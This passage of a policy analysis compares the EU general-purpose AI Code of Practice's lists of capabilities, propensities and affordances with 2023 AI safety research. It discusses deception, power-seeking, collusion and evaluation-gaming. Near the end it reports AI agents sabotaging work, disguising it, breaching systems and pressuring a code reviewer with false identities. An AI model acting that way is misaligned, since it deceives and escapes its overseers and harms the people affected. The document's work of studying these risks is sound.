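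Some of the resemblance to AI safety research may have other causes. The idea of a "source" of risk is older than the 2023 papers. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines a risk source as an element that, alone or in combination, has the potential to give rise to risk. The first draft of the Code defines sources of risk as "elements" that "alone or in combination give rise to risks". The drafters did not name the standard, but they probably took the wording from it or from a text based on it.

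The drafters needed such a definition because Article 56 calls for codes to identify the type and nature of systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate". The first draft accordingly has separate headings for types, nature and sources. The Act and the ISO standard therefore explain why the draft has a category for risk sources, but neither divides that category into capabilities, propensities and affordances.

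The Act also supplied many of the entries in the three groups. Recital 110 lists factors that influence systemic risk, followed by risks that international approaches have identified, and the drafters reused much of both:

| Recital 110 | First draft | Group in the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| level of autonomy | autonomy | capabilities |
| self-replicating or training other models | self-replication and ability to train other models | capabilities |
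| alignment with human intent | misalignment with human intent and/or values | propensities |
| model reliability and model security | lack of reliability and security | propensities |
| model fairness; harmful bias | bias | propensities |
| access to tools | access to tools, including other models | affordances |
| novel or combined modalities | modalities, including novel and combined ones | affordances |
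| release and distribution strategies | release and distribution strategies | affordances |
| potential to remove guardrails | potential to remove guardrails | affordances |

The evidence is strongest for the affordances. The first four of the draft's twelve affordances come from the recital, where they appear next to one another. Annex XIII, which sets out criteria for designating models with systemic risk, accounts for more of the draft's entries. It mentions adaptability to learn new tasks, autonomy and scalability, which the draft combines in a single entry under capabilities. It also mentions the numbers of business users and end-users, which the draft lists under affordances.

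The Act is a nearer source than Apollo's framework for words in the Code like "tools", "distribution" and "guardrails". The lawmakers could have taken those factors from AI safety research, since Apollo had published a similar list in November 2023, but the words are ordinary and the recital cites no paper.

The recital lists reliability, autonomy, tools and guardrails in one sentence without sorting them. The Code classifies unreliability as a propensity, autonomy as a capability and removable guardrails as an affordance. Some of the Code's propensities have no counterpart in the recital, including power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems, both of which Shevlane and colleagues had listed as subjects for alignment evaluations.

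The first draft also contains a simpler scheme. In describing the nature of systemic risks, it gives "model capabilities" and "model distribution" as examples of a risk's origin. This resembles the recital's statement that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". If the drafters had worked from the Act alone, they would probably have stopped at this pair.

The three terms may have been common by late 2024. British guidance had used "propensities" and "affordances" a year earlier, and the interim International AI Safety Report had used "affordances", so a well-read drafter could have known the words without having any particular paper in mind. Common usage explains the vocabulary better than the arrangement, because Apollo's framework made capabilities, propensities and affordances parallel headings and neither of the other documents did.

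But more than one group could have thought of this arrangement independently. After naming what a model can do and what it tends to do, a drafter needs a third category, for the model's circumstances, to complete the list. The definitions by elimination are consistent with this explanation. They are also weak evidence that the drafters did not copy directly from Apollo, whose more precise definitions would have saved them some trouble.

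The terms could also have come from the consultation before the first draft, which drew nearly 430 submissions. Any organisation that tests models could have proposed them there. The 354 responses to the first draft came too late to introduce the terms, because the draft already contained the three groups.

### The experts who led the drafting

IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's biographies of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs. Several had worked on the documents and institutions through which the terms had passed:

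- **Yoshua Bengio** chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. He had co-written the 2023 paper on extreme risks and chaired the International AI Safety Report.
- **Markus Anderljung** was a vice-chair of the group on internal risk management and governance. He had co-written the same paper, and Apollo had thanked him in its framework. He had also spent time on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office.
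- **Daniel Privitera**, a vice-chair under Bengio, was the lead writer of the interim International AI Safety Report. He also founded the KIRA Center, an AI policy organisation in Berlin.
- **Nitarshan Rajkumar**, also a vice-chair under Bengio, had advised the British technology secretary and co-founded the AI Safety Institute in that role. Before that, he was a researcher at Mila, the institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.
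- **Alexander Zacherl** was a vice-chair of the group on risk identification and assessment. He had helped build the AI Safety Institute's technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems.

At least three of these drafters had very probably come across "affordances" in its AI sense, Anderljung through Apollo's framework, and Bengio and Privitera through the interim report, which cites that framework.

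The division of labour weakens the inference somewhat. The group on risk identification and assessment was mainly responsible for the list of systemic risks and their sources. Matthias Samwald chaired it, with Zacherl and Marta Ziosi as vice-chairs. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, addressed its comments on the list to this group in its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024). Bengio and Anderljung led other groups, so Zacherl was the closest to the text of the five people above, and his link is to the British institute. However, the groups worked closely together, and all thirteen experts signed the draft's opening statement.

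Drafters who knew the distinction from AI safety research and the institutions around it most likely used it to organise material from the Act. Some people in that field were also involved in the drafting, the research used the terms before the Code did, and the set of three terms is unusual. No citation or published drafting record identifies who proposed the groups, and the evidence does not make Apollo's paper a likelier direct source than conversations among people who had read it.

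### Objections and replies

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Much of the criticism concerned this choice of risks and whether it gave too much weight to the interests of safety researchers and large AI companies.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a blog post based on the company's submission, objects to the word "dangerous" because the Act's own term, "high-impact capabilities", covers more. A model that writes software for critical systems, or summarises people's histories for decisions on their unemployment benefits, may have a high impact without being dangerous in the sense of helping an attacker. If it does the job badly, it could cause a worldwide outage like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike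 update in 2024. Hugging Face thought such unintentional harm from hasty deployment was likely to be the main form of systemic harm, and that the draft almost entirely missed it.

Hugging Face also called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It considered large-scale manipulation too dependent on context to measure in a model alone. It argued that automated AI research was not a risk in itself and was at most a factor in other risks. It suspected that the drafters had chosen these categories because the largest developers already used them in their safety policies and would readily accept them. In its view, smaller developers would then have to follow priorities they had no part in setting, with little shared evidence to work from. The company has an interest here, since many of its users are small or open-source developers.

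The suspicion about large developers is plausible, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the Act. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, control, disinformation and discrimination, so the drafters had a legal reason to include most of the six regardless of what the companies preferred. The charge of speculation has become weaker in one respect, because in 2026 AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The complaint about a missing definition remains more convincing.

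Civil society groups wanted more attention to fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, accepted that the Code should weigh the likelihood and severity of risks. But CDT (2024) criticised the draft for neglecting proven harm to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". ALLAI called the list of systemic risks insufficient.

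The drafters responded in the second draft, without naming any submission. They dropped "dangerous" from the group names and explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They moved automated AI research from the list of risks to the list of capabilities, almost exactly as Hugging Face had asked. They renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight", although the final Code returned to the old name. Signatories would also have to consider other risks, including privacy infringements, harm from malfunctioning models and failures due to reliance on a small number of models. The match with Hugging Face's comments suggests that the comments had some effect, but other respondents may have made the same points.

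The drafters responded to criticism that the risks lacked a scientific consensus by publishing their criteria for selecting risks. One criterion was that major international frameworks should sufficiently recognise a risk. Their examples of such frameworks were the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the interim International AI Safety Report, a report by a UN advisory body and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

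This check was less independent than it looks. Bengio had chaired the interim report and Privitera had been its lead writer. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, sat on the UN body, and Anderljung belonged to an OECD expert group on the future of AI. The drafters were therefore partly citing their own earlier judgement. This is no sign of bad faith, since people with this expertise tend to sit on several such bodies. Another criterion was that existing work by providers, scientists or others should have shown that aspects of a risk can be assessed. This favoured risks that AI companies and safety researchers were already testing for.

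The AI Office had a different reservation about the list, which it explained in a note in the second draft. It pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, and that the selected risks might therefore belong in its own guidelines. Because the note covers the choice of risks but not the section on sources, the AI Office did not question the three groups there. Hugging Face did not criticize them in its post either. It proposed sorting risks by how they arise, for example through inappropriate deployment in critical settings or through the scaling up of abuse. This approach would be compatible with a separate list of sources.

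Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) welcomed parts of the Code's third draft but objected that it enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) judged the draft mostly acceptable. She recalled a rumour that companies could disregard the Act if they met the "fantastic requirements of the AGI / Safety narrative believers", but said it was wrong because a court would treat efforts to follow the Code as only one piece of evidence. The drafters had written from the start that adherence to the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

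ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), published after the final Code, argues that AI safety practice often leaves out health, safety and fundamental rights or treats them as merely technical matters, and that someone must translate between the technical, ethical, legal and social sides. The drafters had attempted this at least once, in the second draft, when they added "lawlessness" to the propensities. They defined it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that similarly situated persons would have, or to the legally protected interests of those affected. Testing for this propensity requires knowledge of the law as well as of the model.

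## The Code's three lists compared with the 2023 research

Appendix 1.3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter names 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The Future of Life Institute reproduces all three lists. Two papers from 2023 contain comparable lists. Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, five behaviours to look for in alignment evaluations, and nine settings that a developer can adjust when it deploys a model. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research named four factors that determine a system's affordances. The appendix cites neither paper, so the evidence here that the Code borrowed from them consists of shared content and wording, and dates.

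The researchers wrote for people who design tests and audits, while the Code's drafters wrote for companies that have to identify systemic risks. The drafters called their entries "non-exhaustive, potential" sources of risk, so a company cannot ignore a danger just because the appendix leaves it out, and a model that matches an entry is not necessarily dangerous.

### Capabilities

| Capability in the Code | Closest match in Shevlane and colleagues |
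|---|---|
| 1. Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber-offense |
| 2. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and other weapon acquisition or proliferation | Weapons acquisition |
| 3. Capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights | None |
| 4. Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Deception; persuasion and manipulation |
| 5. Operating autonomously | None as a capability; autonomy was a deployment variable |
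| 6. Adaptively learning new tasks | None |
| 7. Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Long-horizon planning; part of political strategy |
| 8. Self-reasoning | Situational awareness |
| 9. Evading human oversight | Parts of self-proliferation and cyber-offense |
| 10. Self-replicating, self-improving or modifying its own implementation environment | Self-proliferation; part of AI development |
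| 11. Automating AI research and development | AI development |
| 12. Processing several modalities, such as text, images and audio | None |
| 13. Using tools, including "computer use" | None as a capability; tool use was a deployment variable |
| 14. Controlling physical systems | None as a capability; robot control was an example of tool use |

Eight of the nine dangerous capabilities in the 2023 list appear in the Code, either in their own entry or in a shared one. This is only moderate evidence that the drafters worked from that list, because by late 2024 the AI Act and several companies' safety policies covered many of the same dangers.

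Political strategy is the exception. Shevlane and colleagues gave high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs as an example of it, so "forecasting, or strategising" in the Code covers part of the idea. But that entry doesn't mention politics, and a company could test its model on business plans and decide that was enough. The gap is widest for a model that helps a faction take power without deceiving anybody, for example by working out which generals to win over first. Elsewhere, the appendix lists "concentration of power" among examples of risks for companies to consider, which gives a careful company a reason to test for this skill anyway.

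The first draft still used the paper's term "situational awareness". In the second, which the European Commission published in December 2024, the drafters replaced it with "self-reasoning". They defined self-reasoning as an ability to reason about and modify the environment, including the model's own implementation. The new definition left out the ability to recognise a test, which matters most to testers. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored test recognition as an example and moved self-modification to the entry on replication.

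The final entry is still less specific than the 2023 one. Shevlane and colleagues asked whether a model can tell training, evaluation and real use apart, but the Code mentions only evaluation. A model that recognises training might behave well there to keep its developer from changing its goals, which is a different problem from cheating on a test. Shevlane and colleagues also included plain knowledge, such as who has administrative access to the model, whereas "self-reasoning" better describes working out facts about itself that nobody taught it, such as inferring from the dates in its files that its surroundings are fake.

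Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet. The Code's drafters included several, among them learning new tasks, handling several modalities and using tools. These entries do little to distinguish dangerous models, because nearly every leading model has these abilities. But the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a general ability can meet that definition whether or not it is dangerous. General abilities can also make a specialised skill more useful to a criminal. For example, a model that knows chemistry is more help to a poisoner if it can also read photographs of his equipment.

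In March 2025, the drafters considered adding a recital explaining that many of the listed capabilities have beneficial uses and do not necessarily mean that a model poses a systemic risk. The final chapter has no such recital, although the word "potential" implies much the same thing.

The entry on fundamental rights appeared only in the final text. It names a consequence rather than a skill, so a tester must first decide which skills to test, such as recognising faces in a crowd or guessing people's religion from their messages. In the same revision, the drafters gave "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of misalignment with human values.

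Both additions may be a response to criticism. The third draft had dropped large-scale discrimination from the main systemic risks, and the drafters explained that other laws and other parts of the Act were better suited to some of the risks they had removed. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, human rights organisations condemned the treatment of fundamental rights as a "downgrading". The firm describes the final Code as an attempted compromise, in which rights stay off the list of specified risks but companies must consider a broad set of factors when looking for further risks. The two additions fit this description, though the timing alone does not prove that criticism prompted them. A vague entry may be enough to make companies consider rights, and the drafters don't have to predict which skills will threaten those rights.

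### Propensities

| Propensity in the Code | Closest match in Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Misalignment with human intent | Pursuing goals that differ from those of the developer or user |
| 2. Misalignment with human values | No separate item |
| 3. Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive | The general definition of what alignment evaluations test |
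| 4. Tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources of information | None |
| 5. Discriminatory bias | None; existing tests covered it |
| 6. Lack of performance reliability | None; incompetence was out of scope |
| 7. Lawlessness | None |
| 8. "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | Pursuing different goals; power-seeking; in part, resisting shutdown |
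| 9. "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | Collusion with other AI systems against human interests |
| 10. Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | None |

The third entry is the closest match in wording. Shevlane and colleagues defined alignment evaluations as tests of whether a model has the propensity to "harmfully apply its capabilities", and the Code refers to a tendency "to deploy capabilities in harmful ways". The Code's phrase first appeared in the third draft. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung worked on both texts, so either could have supplied it, but the phrase is also a natural way to express the idea.

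In the paper, this phrase defines the whole category, but in the Code it is one of ten entries, so the entries overlap. For example, a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes matches the first, third and eighth entries. This overlap does little harm in a checklist, where considering a danger twice is better than missing it, but it would be a serious flaw in a classification that researchers used to count cases.

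The eighth entry's term "goal-pursuing" is less exact than the wording in the 2023 paper, where Shevlane and colleagues asked about long-term, real-world goals that the developer or user had not supplied. By itself, the term describes any agent that keeps working until it has fixed a bug. The entry is more exact about "resistance to goal modification", because the drafters added "harmful" before that phrase in the third draft. Some resistance is desirable, and Shevlane and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model resists users who try to build it into an autonomous agent with harmful goals.

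Resistance to shutdown has no separate entry in the Code's three lists, but the idea remains in the Code's description of loss of control, which includes humans losing the ability to "shut down a model".

Hallucination, bias and unreliability widen the term "propensity" more than any other entries. A model hallucinates when it makes up false information and presents it as fact. If it invents a court case when it could have answered "I don't know", it is favouring one behaviour over another that it could also show, which is a propensity in Apollo's sense. A model that misreads an X-ray because it cannot tell a tumour from a shadow lacks a capability. Apollo's definition also excludes random errors, because Sharkey and colleagues counted only behaviours that could be useful to the system or a user.

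A developer who classes both a lack of skill and a tendency to mislead as "propensities" could choose the wrong remedy. More training on X-rays may fix a lack of skill, but greater skill will not stop a model from misleading people and may make it better at doing so.

The law has reason to cover both harmful tendencies and poor performance, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of which of the two caused it. A coding agent that deletes a hospital's records by mistake falls outside the scope of the 2023 paper, but the Code covers it under "lack of performance reliability". The drafters could hardly have put this defect in the first list, which contains things that models can do.

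The Code's four specified systemic risks are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their descriptions mention misalignment, deception and power-seeking, but not hallucination, bias, unreliability or lawlessness. The propensities left out therefore matter mainly when a company looks for risks beyond the four.

### The origins of "lawlessness" and "mis-coordination"

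Lawlessness and "mis-coordination or conflict" both first appeared in the second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024. This date rules out some publications that look like obvious sources.

The research closest to the entry on lawlessness is by Cullen O'Keefe, who argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warned of "lawless AI agents", but the *Fordham Law Review* published it nine months after the Code's second draft. O'Keefe had developed the idea earlier, in a series of forum posts from 2022. *Law-Following AI 1* defines a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a set of human rules as if they applied to it as they would to a human. The full title of *Law-Following AI 3* includes the phrase "Lawless AI Agents".

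The Code similarly defines lawlessness by reference to duties that the law would impose on "similarly situated persons". *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains why both definitions need such a comparison. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so telling them to follow the law is a bit like telling cows to follow it. A lawyer who had never read O'Keefe would have met the same problem and could have found the same solution.

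O'Keefe, Bengio and Anderljung also co-wrote, with dozens of others, a 2020 paper on trustworthy AI development that Shevlane and colleagues cite. Because the paper had so many authors, this shows little more than that the three belonged to the same professional community. The drafters may well have known O'Keefe's posts, but the evidence that they borrowed from them is a related word and a similar idea. The Code's standard is also more lenient, requiring "reasonable regard" for legal duties rather than rigorous compliance.

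Lawlessness covers a problem that misalignment with human intent would miss. In the second post of the series, O'Keefe argued that AI systems aligned with their users' intentions would by default have incentives to break the law. A fund manager who wants profits may be happy with an agent that makes them through insider trading. This agent is aligned with its user's intent, but it is lawless because a human trader in its position would have a duty not to trade on inside information. Although nobody called it that, Apollo's 2023 experiment with GPT-4 can therefore count as a test of lawlessness.

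The entry is difficult to measure because laws differ between countries and duties depend on a person's role, so a test would have to specify the country and the role. But European courts often judge people by what was reasonable in their position, so lawyers are more familiar with this kind of standard than with "misalignment with human values".

For mis-coordination and conflict, the natural candidate is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the report distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they get in each other's way despite having compatible aims, come into conflict when their aims clash, and collude when they cooperate at other people's expense, for example by keeping prices high.

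The first draft of the Code mentioned only collusion, and in December the drafters added exactly the other two terms. They cannot have taken them from the published version of the report by Hammond and colleagues, which came out about two months later, in February 2025. Somebody may have seen a manuscript, or proposed the terms in response to the first draft. The two groups could also have shared an older source, possibly Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which the report mentions. Some common origin is likely because all three terms match, but the match doesn't show which origin it was.

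Hammond and colleagues kept these failures separate from seven factors that can lead to them, such as information asymmetries and network effects. The drafters listed the failures as sources of risk, which blurs cause and result. It is also odd to call mis-coordination a propensity of one model, because it arises from how models interact. Suppose agents from two companies each have a habit of retrying immediately when a server is overloaded. Either could use the server without trouble if it were alone, but together they keep it from recovering.

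Still, the entry gives companies a reason to test their models alongside other agents. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already cited a changing environment with many agents as one reason developers cannot foresee all of a model's behaviour before release.

### Affordances and other sources

| Entry in the Code | Factor in Sharkey and colleagues | Deployment variable in Shevlane and colleagues |
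|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to tools, computational power or physical systems | Actuators, interfaces and scaffolding | Tool use |
| 2. Scalability, such as rapid or parallel operation | None | Scale |
| 3. Release and distribution strategies | Extent of distribution | Scale; depth of model access |
| 4. Level of human oversight | Guardrails | Autonomy; oversight and moderation |
| 5. Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | Guardrails | Depth of model access |
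| 6. Vulnerability to model exfiltration, such as leaks or theft | Extent of distribution | None |
| 7. Lack of appropriate infrastructure security | None of the four; security is a separate factor | None |
| 8. Number of business users and end-users | Extent of distribution | Scale |
| 9. Offence-defence balance | None | None |
| 10. Vulnerability of the environment the model may affect | None | None |
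| 11. Lack of appropriate explainability or transparency | None | None |
| 12. Interactions with other AI models or systems | Scaffolding, in part | None |
| 13. Inappropriate use of the model | None | Use restrictions |

The Code has counterparts for three of Apollo's four factors, but not for whether a system interacts with an environment while it learns. A model that browses the live web during training would still match the first entry, but nothing in the Code suggests that training can be a time of special risk. The Code also has no counterparts for three of the nine deployment variables: whether the developer offers one general model or several narrow ones, whether the model can plan across its conversations with many users, and whether the developer modifies the model to make it safer. The last omission is unsurprising because such modifications are meant to reduce risk.

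These matches are weaker evidence of borrowing than those in the other lists, because much of the third list's content also appears in recital 110 or Annex XIII of the Act.

Six of the 13 entries fit Apollo's definition of affordances reasonably well: tools, scalability, distribution, oversight, user numbers and interactions with other AI. These describe what a model can reach, how freely it can act or how widely it runs. Three more, on guardrails, exfiltration and infrastructure security, describe weaknesses that could give a model or a criminal more opportunities than the developer intended. Explainability is about what people can find out about a model, and inappropriate use is about people giving it an unsuitable job.

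The remaining two are facts about the world. The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can do harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it. If a software company repairs a flaw that a coding agent could have exploited, the balance shifts towards the defenders, even though the agent and its tools are unchanged. The Code also includes the "number, capacity, and motivation" of malicious actors in the balance. Other people's motives can hardly be called an affordance of the model, though a server with a known flaw arguably could be.

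The heading avoids this claim by adding "and other systemic risk sources". However, the drafters did not mark which entries are affordances, and the glossary does not define "affordance", "capability" or "propensity". The Code also uses "affordances" without that addition, for instance when it defines a "similar model" as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A company therefore has to decide for itself whether two otherwise identical models are still similar if one has a hundred times as many users.

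Including facts about the world nevertheless makes sense under the Act, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Nobody can estimate either without knowing who might attack and how well potential victims can protect themselves. Shevlane and colleagues also recognised that such facts matter, and named the resilience of human civilisation among the factors that model evaluations cannot measure. They were describing a limit of testing, whereas the Code's drafters were listing everything a company should consider, including facts it would have to get from security experts or public statistics.

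### Resistance to misuse, deception and tool use

Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment evaluations to check whether a model resists malicious users. The Code doesn't list this resistance as a propensity. Its nearest entry is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" in the third list, which describes a weakness in the model's protection rather than something a good model does.

The new wording fits an attack in which someone downloads a model's weights and retrains it until it stops refusing, because this removes a guardrail. It fits less well when someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusals, since nothing has been removed and the model will still refuse other users. Read literally, the entry also excludes a model that never had guardrails and helps any criminal who asks. A company would have to record that problem under misalignment with human values or the tendency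 to use capabilities harmfully.

The entry is useful to a regulator because it applies however a developer prevents misuse. Apollo treated a trained refusal as a propensity and a separate filter as a limit on affordances. Both can fail under attack, and the victim is harmed either way. The entry also suits models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them or leave out the filter.

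The 2023 paper listed deception only as a capability, while the first draft of the Code listed it as both a capability and a propensity. The second draft kept only the tendency to "deceive", so no entry on deception covered a model that could lie expertly but seldom did. The third draft restored the capability and made deceiving an example of using capabilities harmfully. The final Code separates the ability to deceive from the inclination to do so more clearly than the 2023 paper did, because the paper's list of alignment behaviours did not name deception.

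The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including a model's underperforming when it detects an evaluation. This resembles the wording of the interim International AI Safety Report, which refers to AI systems that "systematically induce false beliefs". Bengio and Daniel Privitera worked on both the report and the Code, so the report is a plausible source, though both texts could have taken the phrase from earlier research.

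The definition doesn't mention intent. A medical chatbot that consistently gives the wrong dose for a drug systematically produces false beliefs, so it would count as deceptive even if the cause was a misprint in its training data. This behaviour would also match the entry on hallucination. But a definition that required intent would be hard to apply, because testers can observe what a model tells people but not its intent, and it would give companies an easy defence.

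The drafters' clearest gain in precision was on tool use. The second draft listed only access to tools, as an affordance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added the capability to use them. An agent that has a web browser but cannot operate it matches the affordance entry but not the capability entry. Sharkey and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2023, writing that scaffolding programs influence a system's affordances, while the accompanying prompts shape its capabilities.

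The drafters divided two other subjects in the same way. The Code lists the ability to control physical systems as a capability and access to those systems as an affordance. It also lists operating autonomously as a capability, but covers the degree of autonomy that people allow a model in its entry on human oversight. A company can reduce a model's access or permitted autonomy without retraining it.

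The Code's drafters were less certain about where to put some other items. In March 2025, they moved the processing of several modalities from affordances to capabilities, and scalability from capabilities to affordances. The first move is easy to justify, because a model either can or cannot interpret an image. Scalability is harder to place, because the number of copies that can run at once depends on both the model's size and how many computers its operator has.

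## How the Code's duties use the distinction

A company that signs the Code uses the three lists in Appendix 1.3 early on, when it identifies the systemic risks its model poses. Later duties mention "capabilities", "propensities" and "affordances" without referring to the lists, and often use only one or two of the three terms. The table follows the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Safety and Security chapter.

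| Duty or rule | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks (Measure 2.1) | named | named | named |
| Trigger points for lighter tests (Measure 1.2) | not named | not named | optional |
| Model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | named | named | named |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | required | optional | not named |
| Exemption from security duties (Commitment 6) | decisive | not named | not named |
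| Updates to the report on a model (Measure 7.6) | named | named | named |
| Definition of a "similar model" | named | named | named |
| Test for a "similarly safe or safer" model (Appendix 2.2) | benchmark scores and known differences | known differences | not named |

Affordances are missing from the three rows that decide how strictly a company has to treat a model.

### Identifying risks and noticing changes

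Signatories must assess the four specified risks for every model the chapter covers. A company cannot drop loss of control from its assessment even if its model shows no power-seeking, though it can use that finding when it estimates how large the risk is. To find further risks, signatories compile a list of candidates, analyse the nature and sources of each, and then decide which ones are systemic. They use the lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances when they analyse the sources.

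Signatories also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose and justify. The Code lists time, training compute and affordances among the possible ways to define these points. For example, a company might retest its coding agent every three months or whenever the agent gains a new tool.

Sharkey and colleagues had recommended an audit for any change in affordances. The Code comes closer to this in its rules for the Model Report, in which a company explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The drafters' examples include a material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances, such as access to additional tools. An update requires a new full risk assessment, and if the company made the change deliberately,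 it must complete both before putting the change on the market. Under Sharkey and colleagues' wording, even a trivial plug-in would call for an audit. The Code avoids this by covering only material changes, but it leaves companies to judge which changes are material.

### Similar models

Signatories must take into account what they know about "similar models", including those of other companies. For example, a serious incident caused by a similar model can be a reason for them to update their own Model Report.

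Providers have lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". They need not bring in external evaluators, publish a summary of the Model Report or update the report every six months. A model qualifies if it meets three conditions when compared with a reference model that already counts as safe. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, the model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, and the provider must know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that would materially increase the risk.

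The company thus needs test scores for capabilities, but for propensities it only needs to be unaware of a problem. Suppose it trains a cheaper version of its coding agent that scores slightly lower on every benchmark but breaks into servers unasked ten times as often. The cheaper agent meets the benchmark condition, and it fails the last condition only if somebody has noticed the break-ins. However, the Code requires a safety margin for missing information, which should discourage a company from failing to look for problems.

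### What an evaluation has to measure

Measure 3.2 uses "and/or" in its list of what signatories evaluate, so a company could read it as permission to test capabilities alone. But the company's evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, and the company must estimate the risk of loss of control, which the Code attributes partly to misalignment and power-seeking. That estimate would be hard to defend if the company had measured only capabilities.

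Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. This standard is harder to meet for propensities than for capabilities. If an agent breaks into a realistic test server, it can probably break into a similar real one, but an agent that leaves the test server alone may behave differently once deployed.

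### The elicitation problem

The evaluations must also use state-of-the-art elicitation. The Code's glossary defines elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that testers can measure the full range "that can likely be attained".

The definition makes sense for capabilities. Suppose a coding agent breaks into a test server in 10% of attempts, and in 60% after testers improve its instructions. The higher figure better measures what the agent can do, because instructions to break in raise the success rate only if the agent has the skill to follow them.

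Suppose the testers want to know how often the agent breaks in without being asked. It does so in 1% of runs with neutral instructions, and in 20% when they tell it that only results matter. Neither figure is more accurate, because each applies to the agent under one set of instructions. If the testers train the agent to stop refusing, they change the tendency itself, so they are measuring an agent that the company does not plan to sell.

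AISI's tests of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview illustrate how strongly the set-up affects a model's behaviour. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model did not start sabotage on its own when given a research task. When testers started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise what it was doing.

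The definition is also odd for affordances. Testers decide which tools a model gets, so they "enhance" its affordances by giving it more tools, and can then measure the result by checking their own settings.

The best defence of the definition is that a regulator needs to know how badly a model might behave as well as how it usually behaves. On this reading, eliciting a propensity means searching the circumstances a model is likely to encounter for those that bring out its worst behaviour. Apollo's researchers did something like this when they looked for a scenario in which GPT-4 would trade illegally. Appendix 3.2 supports this reading, because under it signatories must match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model, as well as the elicitation skills of the relevant criminals. The Model Report must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the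 fully elicited model, so the AI Office is unlikely to mistake the worst case for the normal one.

This defence is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download. A criminal can train such a model to behave in almost any way, so the worst propensity someone could likely give it is about as harmful as its capabilities allow. Measuring that propensity separately from the model's capabilities therefore adds little.

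Even for capabilities, testers cannot always know when they have done enough. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that, for misuse, testers may be able to justify the assumption that they have elicited enough, because they can work with a model without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. For harm that a model causes autonomously, they would have to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and the paper found no way to justify that assumption. It called for regulators to make developers list such assumptions and to halt development if the justifications were inadequate. The Code requires part of this. Signatories must describe how they elicited the model and under which foreseeable conditions their safety case would fail, but Appendix 3.2 sets a concrete minimum only for misuse and for expected uses.

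### AISI's runs in July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a capability test that unexpectedly produced evidence about propensity. AISI did not run it under the Code, but the case is a good way to try out the Code's vocabulary. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous use.

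In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

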